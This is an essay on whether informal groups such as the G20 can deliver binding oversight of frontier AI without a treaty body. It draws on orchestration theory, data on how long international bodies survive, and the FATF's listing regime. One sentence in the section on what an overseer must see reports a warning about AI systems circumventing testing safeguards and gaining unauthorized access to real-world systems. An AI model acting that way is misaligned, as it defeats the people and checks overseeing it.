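# Can informal orchestration deliver binding AI safety oversight without a new treaty body?

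## Orchestration, informal bodies and what "binding" means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones. A few companies build these models, and no worldwide organization has the authority to inspect them. Governments that want to change this could negotiate a treaty that creates a new organization with its own inspectors, as they did for nuclear materials. Or they could work through informal groups such as the G7 and the G20, which have no treaty or inspectors but can enlist existing agencies.

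On 2 September 2026 every G20 member endorsed the Carolina Principles, a non-binding American text that advises against new regulatory bodies for AI, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). But on 21 September the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), in which leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and "enable verification". By the next day 21 countries had signed, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), but the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not. Australia, Canada and Germany endorsed both texts, which suggests that neither yet commits its signatories to much. Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency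 in 2027, has since proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

Political scientists have a theory of how informal orchestration works and where it fails. The theory bears on whether orchestration could ever produce oversight that a developer cannot simply opt out of.

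### How orchestration works

*Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) defines orchestration as enlisting an intermediary, which joins voluntarily, in pursuit of a shared goal. The orchestrator (say, the G7) wants to influence a target (say, AI companies) but lacks the staff, expertise or authority to do so itself. It therefore looks for an intermediary with roughly the same goal, such as the OECD, a treaty organization of mostly wealthy countries that does economic research and sets standards. The orchestrator offers the intermediary material help (money or staff) or "ideational" help (guidance, formal approval or political endorsement), and the intermediary deals with the target directly.

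The orchestrator cannot give the intermediary orders. It can attach conditions to its support and try to shape how the intermediary sees the problem. If the intermediary declines or starts to pursue its own goals, the orchestrator has no other means of influencing it.

Delegation is the familiar alternative to orchestration. A principal conditionally grants authority to an agent, pays it, monitors it, punishes it for slacking, and can take the authority back. Abbott and colleagues describe this as hard control, in contrast to the soft inducements of orchestration. *Orchestration* (2015), a book chapter by the same four scholars, adds two modes that use no third party: hierarchy, in which a governor commands the target, and collaboration, in which the governor and the target cooperate. By this scheme, much AI diplomacy isn't orchestration. Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris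 Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands published that November. Where the companies in it make promises directly to the governments, that is collaboration.

Delegation and orchestration tend to fail in opposite ways. In delegation, the principal has hard means of control, so it can pick the most skilled agent and worry less about what the agent wants. The usual result is an agent that is capable but unwilling. For example, from the 1980s many municipalities hired private firms to run their water supply under contracts that specified price, quality and maintenance. But many of the firms persistently underinvested in maintenance, and many of the towns eventually took the service back.

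An orchestrator has to choose intermediaries that share its goals and accept whatever ability they have, so it risks relying on one that is willing but incapable. After the war in Kosovo, foreign donors who wanted ethnic reconciliation found eager partners in multi-ethnic citizens' groups, but every side despised these groups because they refused to take sides. The donors could have made them more influential only by urging them to take a side, which would have defeated the purpose.

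Hard and soft control overlap in practice, including in inspection, which matters for AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and states accept its on-site visits only as long as they don't see it as the tool of any one state. A treaty inspectorate therefore gets its authority through a formal grant, but it works well only if its members cannot easily steer it afterwards, so governments don't face a strict choice between hard and soft control.

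Governments and international organizations often choose orchestration over delegation, the harder mode, because someone can veto delegation. Delegation usually needs formal approval, and Abbott and colleagues point to the trouble American presidents have in getting treaties through the Senate. Orchestration attracts less attention. Some states wanted to keep a monopoly on reporting disease outbreaks within their borders, but the World Health Organization built up internet-based reporting networks anyway, and states ratified what it had done after the networks proved useful against SARS. However, governments that regard a goal as vital tend to insist on hard control and accept the burdens that come with it. Both pressures are strong for frontier AI. Many leaders describe the stakes as enormous, but several of the states whose consent matters most are unwilling to found a new body, so if states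 orchestrate, it will be largely because they could not agree to delegate.

### When orchestration fails

Abbott and colleagues expect orchestration to fail when the task could seriously harm whoever carries it out. Their best example is the *condottieri*, the military contractors of Renaissance Italy. The states that hired them wanted quick, cheap victories, but the contractors wanted to earn a living and stay alive. Nobody could force them to fight a battle that threatened their income or their lives, or stop them from changing sides during one. Early modern rulers had a milder version of this problem when they relied on unpaid local notables to collect taxes, because the notables did not tax themselves effectively.

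If the argument carries over to AI, it is dangerous for an agency to find publicly that a leading company has broken the rules, or that a government that funds much of the agency's budget has let it happen. Compiling good practice carries no such risk. We should therefore expect orchestrated bodies to be decent at writing standards and comparing test methods, but to stay silent when someone has to make an accusation.

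Orchestration can also fail when there are few intermediaries, because the orchestrator is less likely to find one that is both willing and able. Few organizations can evaluate a frontier model. But scarcity damages delegation even more than orchestration, because the threat to replace an agent isn't credible when no replacement exists. This is roughly why governments rarely cancel weapons contracts, even when they are late and over budget. A treaty inspectorate for frontier AI would probably be the only one of its kind, so its founders would have the same difficulty disciplining it.

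Intermediaries can also lose interest. Because they volunteered, they can stop, either openly or by reducing their efforts to symbolic gestures. Support from the orchestrator doesn't reliably prevent this and can even cause it. After the European Single Market opened in 1992, governments helped their domestic banks grow into national champions. As the banks grew, they came to depend less on their home markets, and in the early 2010s many lobbied for European supervision to replace the national authorities that had supported them.

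When the intermediary cannot do the job and everyone keeps up appearances, orchestration decays into what Abbott and colleagues call "whitewashing".

They also argue in orchestration's favor that, unless delegation is a viable alternative, "the correct counterfactual for assessing orchestration is the ..." Fairly weak orchestration may still be the best available option, and it is a mistake to fault it for falling short of an inspectorate that nobody is going to build.

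This seems right, but much depends on the "unless", which requires showing that a treaty body is out of reach and not merely unpopular with certain governments in a certain year. Frontier AI would also face some regulation without orchestration, since the European Union's AI Act is already in force, as Stan (2026) notes in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*. The practical question is therefore whether adding an informal arrangement to national and regional laws improves on those laws alone. Whitewashing could make things worse if governments cite a hollow international scheme as their reason not to legislate.

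### Informal bodies and treaty bodies

The orchestrators discussed here are mostly informal intergovernmental organizations, or "informal bodies". Vabulas and Snidal (2020), in *Cooperation under Autonomy*, set three conditions for an informal body. Three or more states take part, and they send people senior enough to make political commitments. The states share explicit expectations, which they may write down in a communiqué or a memorandum, but they have no treaty. They meet repeatedly without a permanent secretariat, so one member usually hosts the meetings or the chair rotates, as it does in the G20. A formal intergovernmental organization, or treaty body, such as the United Nations, NATO or the IAEA, has a treaty that its members have ratified and a permanent staff that works between meetings.

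Many organizations fall in between. The Asia-Pacific Group, which deals with money laundering, has a secretariat but no treaty. The Euro-Group, in which the finance ministers of the euro countries meet, has had a treaty basis since 2009 but no secretariat. A treaty creates a legal duty, while a secretariat provides staff who have time to read reports, visit sites and notice things. States can set up a secretariat without ratifying anything.

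States often use informal bodies for serious matters. Vabulas and Snidal found that 32% of informal bodies deal mainly with security, compared with 4% of treaty bodies. States guard their autonomy and secrets most closely when survival is at stake, and an informal body threatens neither. The Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003 to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, has no legal status or headquarters, and each member decides case by case whether to join an exercise. It has still organized significant seizures. Informal bodies also rarely disappear, and only 19 of the 149 in the dataset ended without a successor. So the seriousness of frontier AI doesn't by itself rule out the informal route. But states like informal bodies because they give up so little by joining, which would not be true of an overseer that can bind its members.

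### Three senses of "binding"

People use the word "binding" for three different things, and arguments about AI oversight often slide from one to another.

In the legal sense, a binding rule imposes a duty under international law. A state that ratifies a treaty has a duty to the other parties to do what it promised. That duty normally falls on the state, not on companies inside it, so a treaty that required safety tests would usually bind a developer only after a country had written the requirement into its own law.

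A rule can also bind as a duty in national law, or in European Union law, which works in much the same way for a company. A developer's lawyers care about this sense of "binding" because a regulator or court can enforce the duty. Creating the duty requires a legislature to act but no treaty, and a later legislature can undo it.

The last sense covers rules that have no legal force but carry consequences for breaking them. Vabulas and Snidal (2024), in *Soft Pooling*, describe how states use informal bodies to take decisions that are "politically binding in nonlegal ways". Breaking such a rule might lead to lost business, a damaged reputation or exclusion from a useful club. Whether these consequences change anyone's behavior is an empirical question, and the answer varies enormously from case to case.

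Soft law consists of written rules or standards that create no legal duty by themselves but can gain force from other sources, such as national law. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group of 35 countries, imposes no legal obligations on its members, yet it expects them all to apply a common export policy to a tightly specified list of items, and a member can do that through its own export laws. The G20 cannot compel anyone either, but Stan observes that national governments cite its language when they act at home. G20 ministers similarly said in September 2026 that they aimed to build "our own sovereign policy frameworks", informed by the Carolina Principles.

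The Paris Declaration relies more directly on national law. Its signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognized. A company that ignored the Declaration would break a promise, but it would break the law only if a national authority had made the standard compulsory. The value of the commitment therefore depends on the law in Canada, Japan or the United Kingdom.

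None of the three senses of "binding" is enough for binding oversight, which needs a duty that a developer or state cannot drop at will, someone able to check compliance, and consequences for a breach. A ratified treaty with no inspectors or penalties fails that standard. An informal rule could in principle meet it if compliance is actually checked and leaving has serious enough consequences.

### What an overseer would have to see

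Oversight of frontier AI has to cover training, testing, internal use and release. During training, an overseer needs to know which models are being developed, what capabilities they are gaining, and whether the developer can shut them down. During testing, evaluators need enough access to the model to find what the developer missed. Internal use is easy to overlook, but a company's staff may run a powerful model for months before any customer sees it. At release, the overseer needs to know which safeguards come with the model and how easily users can remove them. Incidents at any stage have to be reported soon enough for the report to be useful. The Paris Declaration touches on all of this, including shutdown mechanisms "during training and internal use". *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* asks for mandatory testing before deployment, but it also warns of systems that have circumvented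 testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems. That kind of harm can happen before deployment, so oversight that begins at release is too late. The overseer also has to verify what a company says about itself by checking it against evidence that the company does not control.

### Five tests

Five questions distinguish binding oversight from oversight that only looks binding. A town's restaurant inspections illustrate each one.

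| Test | The question | In the restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Is there a duty? | The law requires a clean kitchen, and the owner cannot opt out. |
| Access | Who can look? | An inspector can walk into the kitchen unannounced. |
| Independence | Can a member block a finding? | No restaurant owner can stop the report. |
| Sanction | What does a violator lose? | The inspector can close the restaurant. |
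| Durability | Does it survive a change of government? | A new mayor cannot end inspections without changing the law. |

Now suppose the town has no inspectors, only a voluntary association of restaurant owners that hands out a hygiene sticker. The association's visitor comes by appointment, and any owner can veto the publication of a bad result, which diplomats call a consensus rule. A restaurant that fails loses its sticker. This arrangement is soft law, and it does badly on every test.

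But suppose the insurers and delivery services in town start to refuse any restaurant without the sticker. An owner who left the association would then lose most of their business, even though no law requires membership. The scheme now has a sanction that makes membership close to obligatory, but it still isn't independent. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, also treat these as separate matters for international bodies, distinguishing how much states hand over to an international staff from whether they give up the national veto. In the town, the heavier penalty may even make the veto problem worse, because an owner who could lose most of their business over a bad report has a stronger reason to block it.

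## How long informal bodies last and how independent they are

An overseer of frontier AI has to outlast the governments that create it. Most of the reported difference in survival between informal bodies and treaty bodies comes from scholars counting the two groups differently. The usual figures show that 13% of informal bodies had ceased to exist by 2017, compared with 34% of treaty bodies. A body can also survive for decades while doing very little.

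### Do informal bodies live longer?

The 13% comes from Vabulas and Snidal's dataset of 149 informal bodies. They started with the *Yearbook of International Organizations*, which lists non-profit international organizations of every kind, and kept the entries that met their three conditions. Then they searched lists of alliances and summits, followed references from one body to another, and asked experts. They left out blocs that bargain inside a treaty body, and also networks of technical officials, such as bank supervisors, who cannot make political commitments. By 2017, 94 of the 149 were still purely informal, 36 had gained a treaty, a secretariat or both, and 19 no longer existed.

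The 34% figure for treaty bodies (178 of 528) comes from Correlates of War, the most widely used dataset of international organizations. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) cites that figure in *Death of international organizations* but compiled a larger dataset, in which 39% of treaty bodies (218 of 561) had died.

These counts use different definitions of death. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's 218 dead organizations include 61 that were replaced by successors and 40 that merged with or joined another organization. The list includes the League of Nations, although the United Nations took over several of its functions. Vabulas and Snidal count a death only when nothing replaced the body, and they treat the G22, G33 and G20 as one body that changed its name. About 110 treaty bodies, or 20%, ended without a successor, so the fairer comparison is 13% with 20%.

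Informal bodies are also much younger. *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, by Manulak and Snidal, reports that their number has grown from 27 to more than 140 since 1990, while the number of treaty bodies has grown only from 320 to 340. Vabulas and Snidal themselves warn that most informal bodies have had less time to die.

Deaths per year of existence are a better measure. The 94 surviving informal bodies had an average age of 19, so they had existed for about 1,790 years in total. Dividing the 19 deaths by that total gives a rate of 1.1% a year. This is an upper limit, because the total leaves out the years that the 55 bodies that died or formalized spent as informal bodies. If those 55 averaged 15 years each, which is a guess, the rate would be about 0.7%.

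Eilstrup-Sangiovanni reports that 5% of treaty bodies ended in the 1980s, 18% in the 1990s and 8% in the 2000s, an average of about 1% a year. Since 1815, roughly half of the treaty bodies that ended have left no successor. If the same was true in these decades, the comparable rate, which counts only those without a successor, is about 0.5% a year. The rate was no higher for young treaty bodies. Of the 218 that ended, 51% did so within 20 years of founding, so about a fifth of all treaty bodies ended by that age. That is again around 1% a year, including those that left successors.

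| Measure of deaths | Informal bodies | Treaty bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Usual figure | 13% | 34% |
| Without a successor | 13% (19 of 149) | 20% (about 110 of 561) |
| Without a successor, per year | 0.7–1.1% | about 0.5% |

So informal bodies probably die at least as often as treaty bodies. The true rate for informal bodies may be higher still, because dead ones are hard to find. Vabulas and Snidal acknowledge that their dataset may overrepresent bodies that left records, and a group of ministers that met a few times in the 1960s may have left almost none. They also count a body as dead only after ten years without activity. With a five-year limit, the share counted as dead rises to 18%, so about eight of the bodies they count as living had been idle for at least five years.

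Still, a rate of 1% a year is low enough that about nine in ten bodies would survive a decade, without a treaty or staff to defend them. A major shock is the bigger worry. The worst decades for treaty bodies were the 1930s and 1940s, when 25% and then 29% of the existing ones ended, and most of today's informal bodies have never faced anything comparable. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also found that security organizations were more likely than economic ones to end without a successor, while technical and scientific organizations were less likely to. An AI overseer would do technical work on a security problem, so it is hard to say which record is the better guide.

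### Becoming formal later

Only about one in ten of Vabulas and Snidal's 149 informal bodies has ever gained a treaty. Eleven gained both a treaty and a secretariat, four gained only a treaty, and 21 gained only a secretariat. The Arctic Council and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations both began as informal bodies and later acquired a treaty and a secretariat. Vabulas and Snidal know of no treaty body that became informal.

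Full formalization also took more than 20 years on average. The Imperial Conference took 34 years to become the Commonwealth, and the Inter-American System of States took 122 to become the Organization of American States. The share of bodies that fully formalize may rise as the younger ones age, but developers now release new frontier models every few months. A plan that relies on an informal AI group becoming a treaty body should explain why it would formalize so much faster than the others.

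Scholars disagree about whether gaining a secretariat makes an informal body formal. *The New Terrain of Global Governance* (Roger and Rowan, 2023) calls an organization informal if states founded it with a non-binding instrument. By that definition, the 21 bodies that added only a secretariat remained informal. This broader definition also raises the count of informal bodies. *Analyzing International Organizations* (2020), an earlier paper by the same two scholars, gathered membership data on 217 informal bodies and estimated that such bodies make up about a third of all operating international organizations. It found as many as 30 informal bodies that the Correlates of War dataset had wrongly listed as formal, including Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation. Some of the "treaty bodies" in the death rates above therefore probably had no founding treaty, which is one more reason to treat those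 rates as rough.

The narrower definition is useful for AI oversight because it separates bodies with staff from those without. States have been more willing to give these bodies staff than a treaty (32 of the 149 gained a secretariat, and 15 gained a treaty).

### Alive, dead or "zombie"

In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) studied 70 international economic organizations between 1948 and 2013 to see whether the surviving ones were doing anything. All of them aimed at free trade among their members, so Gray compared the members' actual trade with what a standard economic model predicts from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and their shared languages and colonial history. An organization counted as alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded at least as much as predicted. It was a "zombie" if it kept operating but its members traded less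 than predicted, and dead if the *Yearbook* left it out or listed it as inactive.

By this measure about 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead. Organizations could move between categories. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade group, stopped meeting in 1994 when Libya refused to take its turn as president, and did not meet in full again until 2012.

The measure is crude, because countries can trade a little or a lot for reasons unrelated to their organization. But Gray's scores agree fairly well with those of other researchers, and a large minority of these organizations probably survived without achieving much.

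Gray argues that organizations stay active when they can attract good staff and those staff have the authority to act. The Caribbean Community is headquartered in Georgetown, Guyana, which was fairly prosperous when the organization began. As the city grew poorer and more violent, the secretariat struggled to fill senior posts.

All 70 organizations had a secretariat at some point, so the 38% figure can't be extended to informal bodies. Vabulas and Snidal give a reason to expect fewer zombies among informal bodies. Secretariat staff have jobs to protect and will fight to keep an organization going, whereas the members of an informal body can just stop attending. On that view, if an informal body still meets, its members still want it.

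I'm not sure that follows.

Members have hardly any reason to end an informal body because it costs so little. Germany, France and Poland founded the Weimar Triangle in 1991 to support political reconciliation and later used it to help Poland join the European Union. Relations among the three cooled after Poland's 2015 election, and in 2018 Angela Merkel was trying to revive the group. If Gray is right that capable staff keep an organization active, bodies with no staff should be especially likely to become inactive.

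*Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray 2026), a more recent policy brief, replaces the three categories with four: life, stagnation, change and decline. It compares an organization's meetings and outputs with its past record and argues that a dormant organization can be politically useful. The OECD's predecessor, which the United States set up in 1948 to coordinate the Marshall Plan, lost its purpose when the aid ran out. It kept meeting through the late 1950s while producing less and less, and its members used those meetings to negotiate its conversion into the OECD in 1961.

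An AI overseer would gain less from dormancy. A dormant treaty body keeps its legal authority and institutional memory, but an informal body has no legal authority, and its memory is scattered among its members' ministries. Developers would also keep training models while the overseer was idle.

### Who does the work

Without a secretariat, an informal body has no staff to investigate anything between meetings, and almost everyone at the meetings works for a member government. Any finding against a member would have to come from other members' officials, who may need that country's help on other matters. Vabulas and Snidal regard the lack of a secretariat as deliberate, because a body without a bureaucracy cannot develop aims independent of its members. *Informal organizations over time* (2024) likewise counts the limit on delegated authority among the main advantages for member states.

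In the G20, the country that holds the rotating chair provides a temporary secretariat, which gives it considerable influence over the agenda until the next country takes over. The shift from the American Carolina Principles to Britain's proposed Manchester Compact suggests how much the G20's approach to AI could change from one year to the next.

Other informal bodies borrow a secretariat. The International Organization for Migration hosts the Global Forum on Migration and Development's small support unit in Geneva but has no influence over the Forum. The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism has a "virtual" secretariat that can do no more than organize meetings. Borrowed staff can help a body last by keeping its files in order when the chair changes. They don't make it more independent, because they assist the members and have no authority to investigate them.

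These arrangements favor countries with large, expert ministries, which can prepare papers and send specialists to every working group. The G7 countries and Russia each belong to 47 to 59 informal bodies, more than any other states, while most smaller and less developed countries belong to 10 to 20. Vabulas and Snidal suggest that African states may prefer treaty bodies because a central staff can give them technical help. *Why the resurgence of power politics favours informal governance* (Biedermann and Stephen, 2025) argues that powerful states see binding commitments as concessions to weaker ones and choose informality to avoid them. *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (Roger, 2016) argues that domestic politics and power shape the choice of informal bodies, as well as efficiency. In an informal AI body, the governments that know most about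 frontier models would probably be those with leading developers at home, and they would also have the most to lose from an adverse finding.

Orchestration partly solves this problem, because an informal body can enlist a treaty body that has its own staff, as the G20 does with the International Monetary Fund. But Biedermann argues in a 2026 typology that the full range of informal methods, including orchestration, is mainly open to general-purpose groups with powerful members. The G20 fits that description better than a specialized AI club would. Findings produced this way would also be only as independent as the enlisted agency's rules allow.

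### What low cost buys

In *Low-Cost Institutions*, published by E-International Relations, Benjamin Faude and Kenneth Abbott, one of the orchestration theorists, group informal bodies with networks of regulators and public-private partnerships as "low-cost institutions". These are cheaper to run than treaty bodies and easier to create, change and leave, and their members give up less sovereignty. States can therefore set one up quickly, leave out countries that would obstruct it, and redesign it when circumstances change. Officials also like having a direct role in international decisions through these institutions, often with less involvement from their legislatures.

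Low-cost institutions may work even when national leaders are on bad terms, because lower-level officials can continue technical cooperation with little publicity. This could help AI testing experts in rival countries compare methods. It would be less useful for overseeing the leading companies, because that oversight is too prominent for politicians to overlook. Abbott and Faude also accept that determined leaders can find such cooperation and stop it.

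Abbott and Faude argue that these informal institutions cannot adopt legally binding rules or carry out strong monitoring and enforcement. They consider treaty bodies the better choice where states disagree sharply over who gains, where cheating is likely, and where it is hard to detect. Frontier AI plausibly meets all three conditions, since the commercial and military stakes are high and a developer can train and use a model in private. Abbott and Faude often prefer a division of labor in which informal bodies share information and build trust while treaty bodies handle commitments and enforcement. Where deadlock rules out a treaty body, they think an informal one may still achieve modest cooperation.

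Their claim about enforcement is probably too strong, though, since outsiders can punish a breach of a non-binding standard, as the insurers did in the restaurant example. Abbott and Faude themselves cite the Financial Action Task Force as an example of a low-cost institution. States created it in 1989 to combat money laundering, and it penalizes countries even though it has no treaty behind it.

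## How the Financial Action Task Force penalizes countries without a treaty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the strongest case for informal enforcement. Up to three times a year it names countries whose controls on money laundering and terrorist financing are weak, and governments work hard to stay off its lists. Many have rewritten their criminal law and let foreign assessors question their officials, although no treaty required it. But researchers disagree about whether a listing costs a country much money, and in one large experiment, companies often ignored the rules their governments had adopted.

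### A secretariat without a treaty

The G7 set up the FATF in 1989 in a very short paragraph of a summit declaration. Its members called it temporary and kept renewing its mandate, according to Oxford International Organizations' *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)* (2015), a legal commentary. Ministers made the mandate open-ended only in 2019, after the FATF had lasted through thirty years of elections in its member countries without any legal protection.

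The *Financial Action Task Force Mandate* (2019) states that it "is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations." Members commit to carry out the FATF's recommendations in full and to undergo published reviews, but a member that broke these commitments would not violate a treaty.

The OECD provides the FATF's secretariat at its Paris headquarters, and FATF members pay for it. The staff take instructions from the FATF's president, who comes from a member government. They support the reviews and help keep them consistent, but the members make the decisions by consensus in a plenary that meets at least three times a year.

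About 40 governments and organizations belong to the FATF. Nine regional bodies apply the same standards elsewhere, bringing the total to more than 200 jurisdictions. Most countries that the FATF can list therefore have no seat of their own in the plenary that makes the decision.

### From recommendation to removal

The procedure rests on 40 recommendations, which include making terrorist financing a crime, requiring banks to report suspicious transactions, and making sure the authorities can find out who really owns a company. The recommendations are soft law until a country writes them into its own statutes, after which its regulators can enforce them against banks.

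Roughly once a decade, a team of outside experts checks each country in a peer review called a "mutual evaluation". Working from a handbook of nearly 200 pages, the team first reads the country's laws and then visits to see whether officials use them. The country sees the draft report and sometimes gets it changed. The plenary then debates and adopts the report, and the FATF publishes the final version. A country can refuse to take part, but the FATF can consider listing it for refusing.

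The report contains two sets of ratings. One covers the country's laws, graded from "compliant" to "non-compliant" on each of the 40 recommendations. The other covers results, graded from high to low on eleven outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers. If enough ratings are poor, a working group reviews the case, and the country normally gets a year to improve before the plenary decides whether to list it.

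Most listed countries go on the "gray list", officially the list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. Their governments make a high-level political commitment to an action plan with deadlines and report on their progress. The "black list" is for countries with more serious failings. The FATF may ask other countries to make their banks run extra checks or, in the worst cases, to apply countermeasures. For North Korea, these include ending correspondent relationships, the arrangements through which one bank makes payments for another abroad.

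The FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 places in June 2026. The FATF removed four of them at its October plenary, and *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial regulator, FIN-FSA, records no additions.

| List | What the FATF asks of other countries | Who is on it |
|---|---|---|
| Gray list | Consider the findings when assessing risk | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen |
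| Black list, extra checks | Make banks examine dealings more closely | Myanmar |
| Black list, countermeasures | Restrict or end financial dealings | Iran, North Korea |

Vietnam could move up. The FATF has told it to make tangible improvements by the next plenary or face unspecified "next steps".

Monaco, one of the four places removed in October, had joined the gray list in June 2024. That year it created a permanent secretariat to support its national committee on the reforms, according to Monaco Life's *FATF recognises Monaco's progress on anti-money laundering reforms but work remains*. The FATF reviewed Monaco's progress in October 2025 and kept it on the list. The reforms received preliminary approval in June 2026, but *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list* (Tanti, 2026) reported that assessors still had to confirm them on site. By the time the plenary removed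 it on 30 October, Monaco had tightened its control of suspicious transactions, made its courts more effective and seized more suspected criminal assets, according to Vesti.ru's *FATF* (2026), a Russian state media report.

Monaco was on the list for 28 months. The three countries removed on the same day as Monaco had been listed for 24 months (Côte d'Ivoire), 36 months (Bulgaria) and 48 months (the Democratic Republic of the Congo). An AI developer could release several generations of models in that time.

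### Why a listing should hurt

The FATF cannot fine anyone. When a country is on the gray list, the FATF does not ask other governments to require extra checks, and it tells them that banks should not cut off entire classes of customers. Any resulting financial harm has to come from banks and investors who decide for themselves that the country is risky.

Regulators encourage banks to take the FATF's lists into account. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reported that the US Treasury's financial crime unit told American institutions to consider the October lists when reviewing their procedures. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026) encouraged firms to consider the gray list in their risk assessments, but noted that the FATF had not asked for stricter checks. A bank that keeps doing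 business in a listed country may have to justify that decision to its supervisor, and it will probably spend more staff time on each customer. If the country is small, the business may no longer be worth the extra work.

Some jurisdictions add legal force. The European Commission has a mandate to identify high-risk countries itself, according to its page *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level*. Banks in the EU must apply extra checks to dealings with those countries.

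In orchestration theory's terms, the FATF enlists regulators it cannot command, and those regulators impose binding rules on banks.

### How much it costs

The political scientist Julia Morse calls this mechanism "market enforcement". Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listing significantly increased the number of states that had made terrorist financing a crime and led international banks to move money out of listed states. From 2010 to 2015, cross-border bank lending to a country was about 14% lower in quarters when it was on a list than in quarters when it was not, a bigger drop than the median country suffered in the Great Recession.

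The finding about laws is hard to attribute to markets alone, because listed countries often face several kinds of pressure at once. Nauru complied after an early FATF listing, but it was also under an American embargo. The number of laws is also a poor measure of enforcement.

An IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* by Kida and Paetzold (2021), estimated an even larger cost. It covered 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and used machine learning to choose which of many economic and political variables to control for. Capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was added to the gray list. Foreign direct investment fell by 3.0% of GDP, portfolio investment (stocks and bonds) by 2.9%, and other flows, such as bank loans, by 3.6%. The paper estimated each figure separately, so the parts don't add up to the total. If investors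 leave because a country's courts and politics are deteriorating in ways the data don't capture, the method will wrongly attribute the lost investment to the listing.

Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, doubted that markets punish listed countries at all. In the fuller version of their study, they reran Morse's analysis of bank lending. Gaps in the data on control variables had cut her sample from 47 listed countries to ten. Dropping the controls barely changed the result for those ten. But when they then included all 47 listed countries, plus 88 that the FATF had never listed, the fall in lending shrank to between 2% and 3% and was no longer statistically significant. They also found no significant fall in foreign direct investment, portfolio inflows or World Bank aid. Most of their estimates suggested that portfolio money was less likely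 to leave a country after a listing.

Their explanation is that banks have better information, so a warning about a whole country adds little. A bank may have to consult dozens or even hundreds of official lists, which often conflict, and it can buy a detailed profile of an individual customer from a specialist company.

This seems the stronger evidence on bank lending, because it uses far more countries. But the countries that end up on the list may be those that a listing hurts least, because governments that expect severe damage have the most reason to reform beforehand. The average cost of a listing remains uncertain, and the IMF paper's 7.6% is probably too high to use as a rule of thumb.

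Governments clearly believe that being blacklisted would hurt them. One official told the political scientist Jason Sharman that the prospect was like "a gun to the head". Industry groups in Thailand and the Philippines have pushed for reform because they feared their countries would be listed, and governments hire consultants to prepare for their reviews. Case-Ruchala and Nance call the penalty a "rational myth". In their account, the procedure looks technical and rigorous, so everyone assumes it has its intended effects, and governments change their laws accordingly.

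Unfounded fear of a listing can still get laws passed, but it is a fragile basis for enforcement because a finance minister who read the research and believed it might decide to put up with one. A new organization would also have to create this kind of fear from nothing. The FATF had been running for 11 years before it first tried to enforce its recommendations in 2000.

### What happens after the law passes

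For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether individual firms follow the rules by posing as consultants who wanted to set up untraceable companies. They sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms that set up companies, in 182 countries. Under the FATF's standards, these firms should establish who the customer is. But 48% of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22% did not ask for any identity documents. Firms that were told about the international rules were no more likely to follow them.

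The violation rates are based on the firms' email replies, before any company was formed, so some firms might have asked for documents later. The rates are still high for rules that nearly every government had endorsed.

Firms in tax havens followed the rules much more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. This is awkward for the FATF's leading members, but it is also some evidence that listing works, because the early lists had mainly targeted tax havens, while American firms had never faced that threat.

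Some governments seem to comply mainly for show. The legal scholar Azinge-Egbiri argued in 2021 that several countries in sub-Saharan Africa present themselves as compliant while doing little about illicit finance. The 2024 Washington Examiner opinion article *Turkey delisting exposes financial watchdog's blind spot* made a similar complaint about Turkey, which left the gray list in June 2024 despite concerns about its support for Hamas. Its writers have a political case to make, but their general point is plausible because assessors can quickly confirm that a parliament has passed a law but need years to see whether prosecutors use it.

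The FATF has responded by giving more weight to results in a new round of reviews. It adopted the first two reports, on Belgium and Malaysia, in October 2025 (*Outcomes FATF Plenary, 22-24 October 2025*). Countries in this round receive a list of the most important fixes and have three years to make them. It is too early to know whether this will change what banks and company-formation firms do.

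### Powerful members and Russia

The FATF has put its own members on the gray list, including Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023, both of which also belong to the G20. Under a strict consensus rule, each could have blocked its own listing. Either the other members persuaded them to accept it, or the FATF doesn't interpret consensus so strictly.

The FATF has never listed the United States, even though its 2016 review gave the country the lowest possible rating on the transparency of company ownership, the same weakness that *Global Shell Games* had exposed. This doesn't prove favoritism, because a single bad rating isn't enough for a listing. Still, American regulators seem unlikely to warn banks about the risks of doing business in their own country.

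None of the 18 places now on the gray list is an FATF member. Since October 2024, the FATF has tried to address this imbalance by prioritizing reviews of its own members, high-income countries, and countries with large financial sectors. It reviews the least developed countries only if they pose a significant risk.

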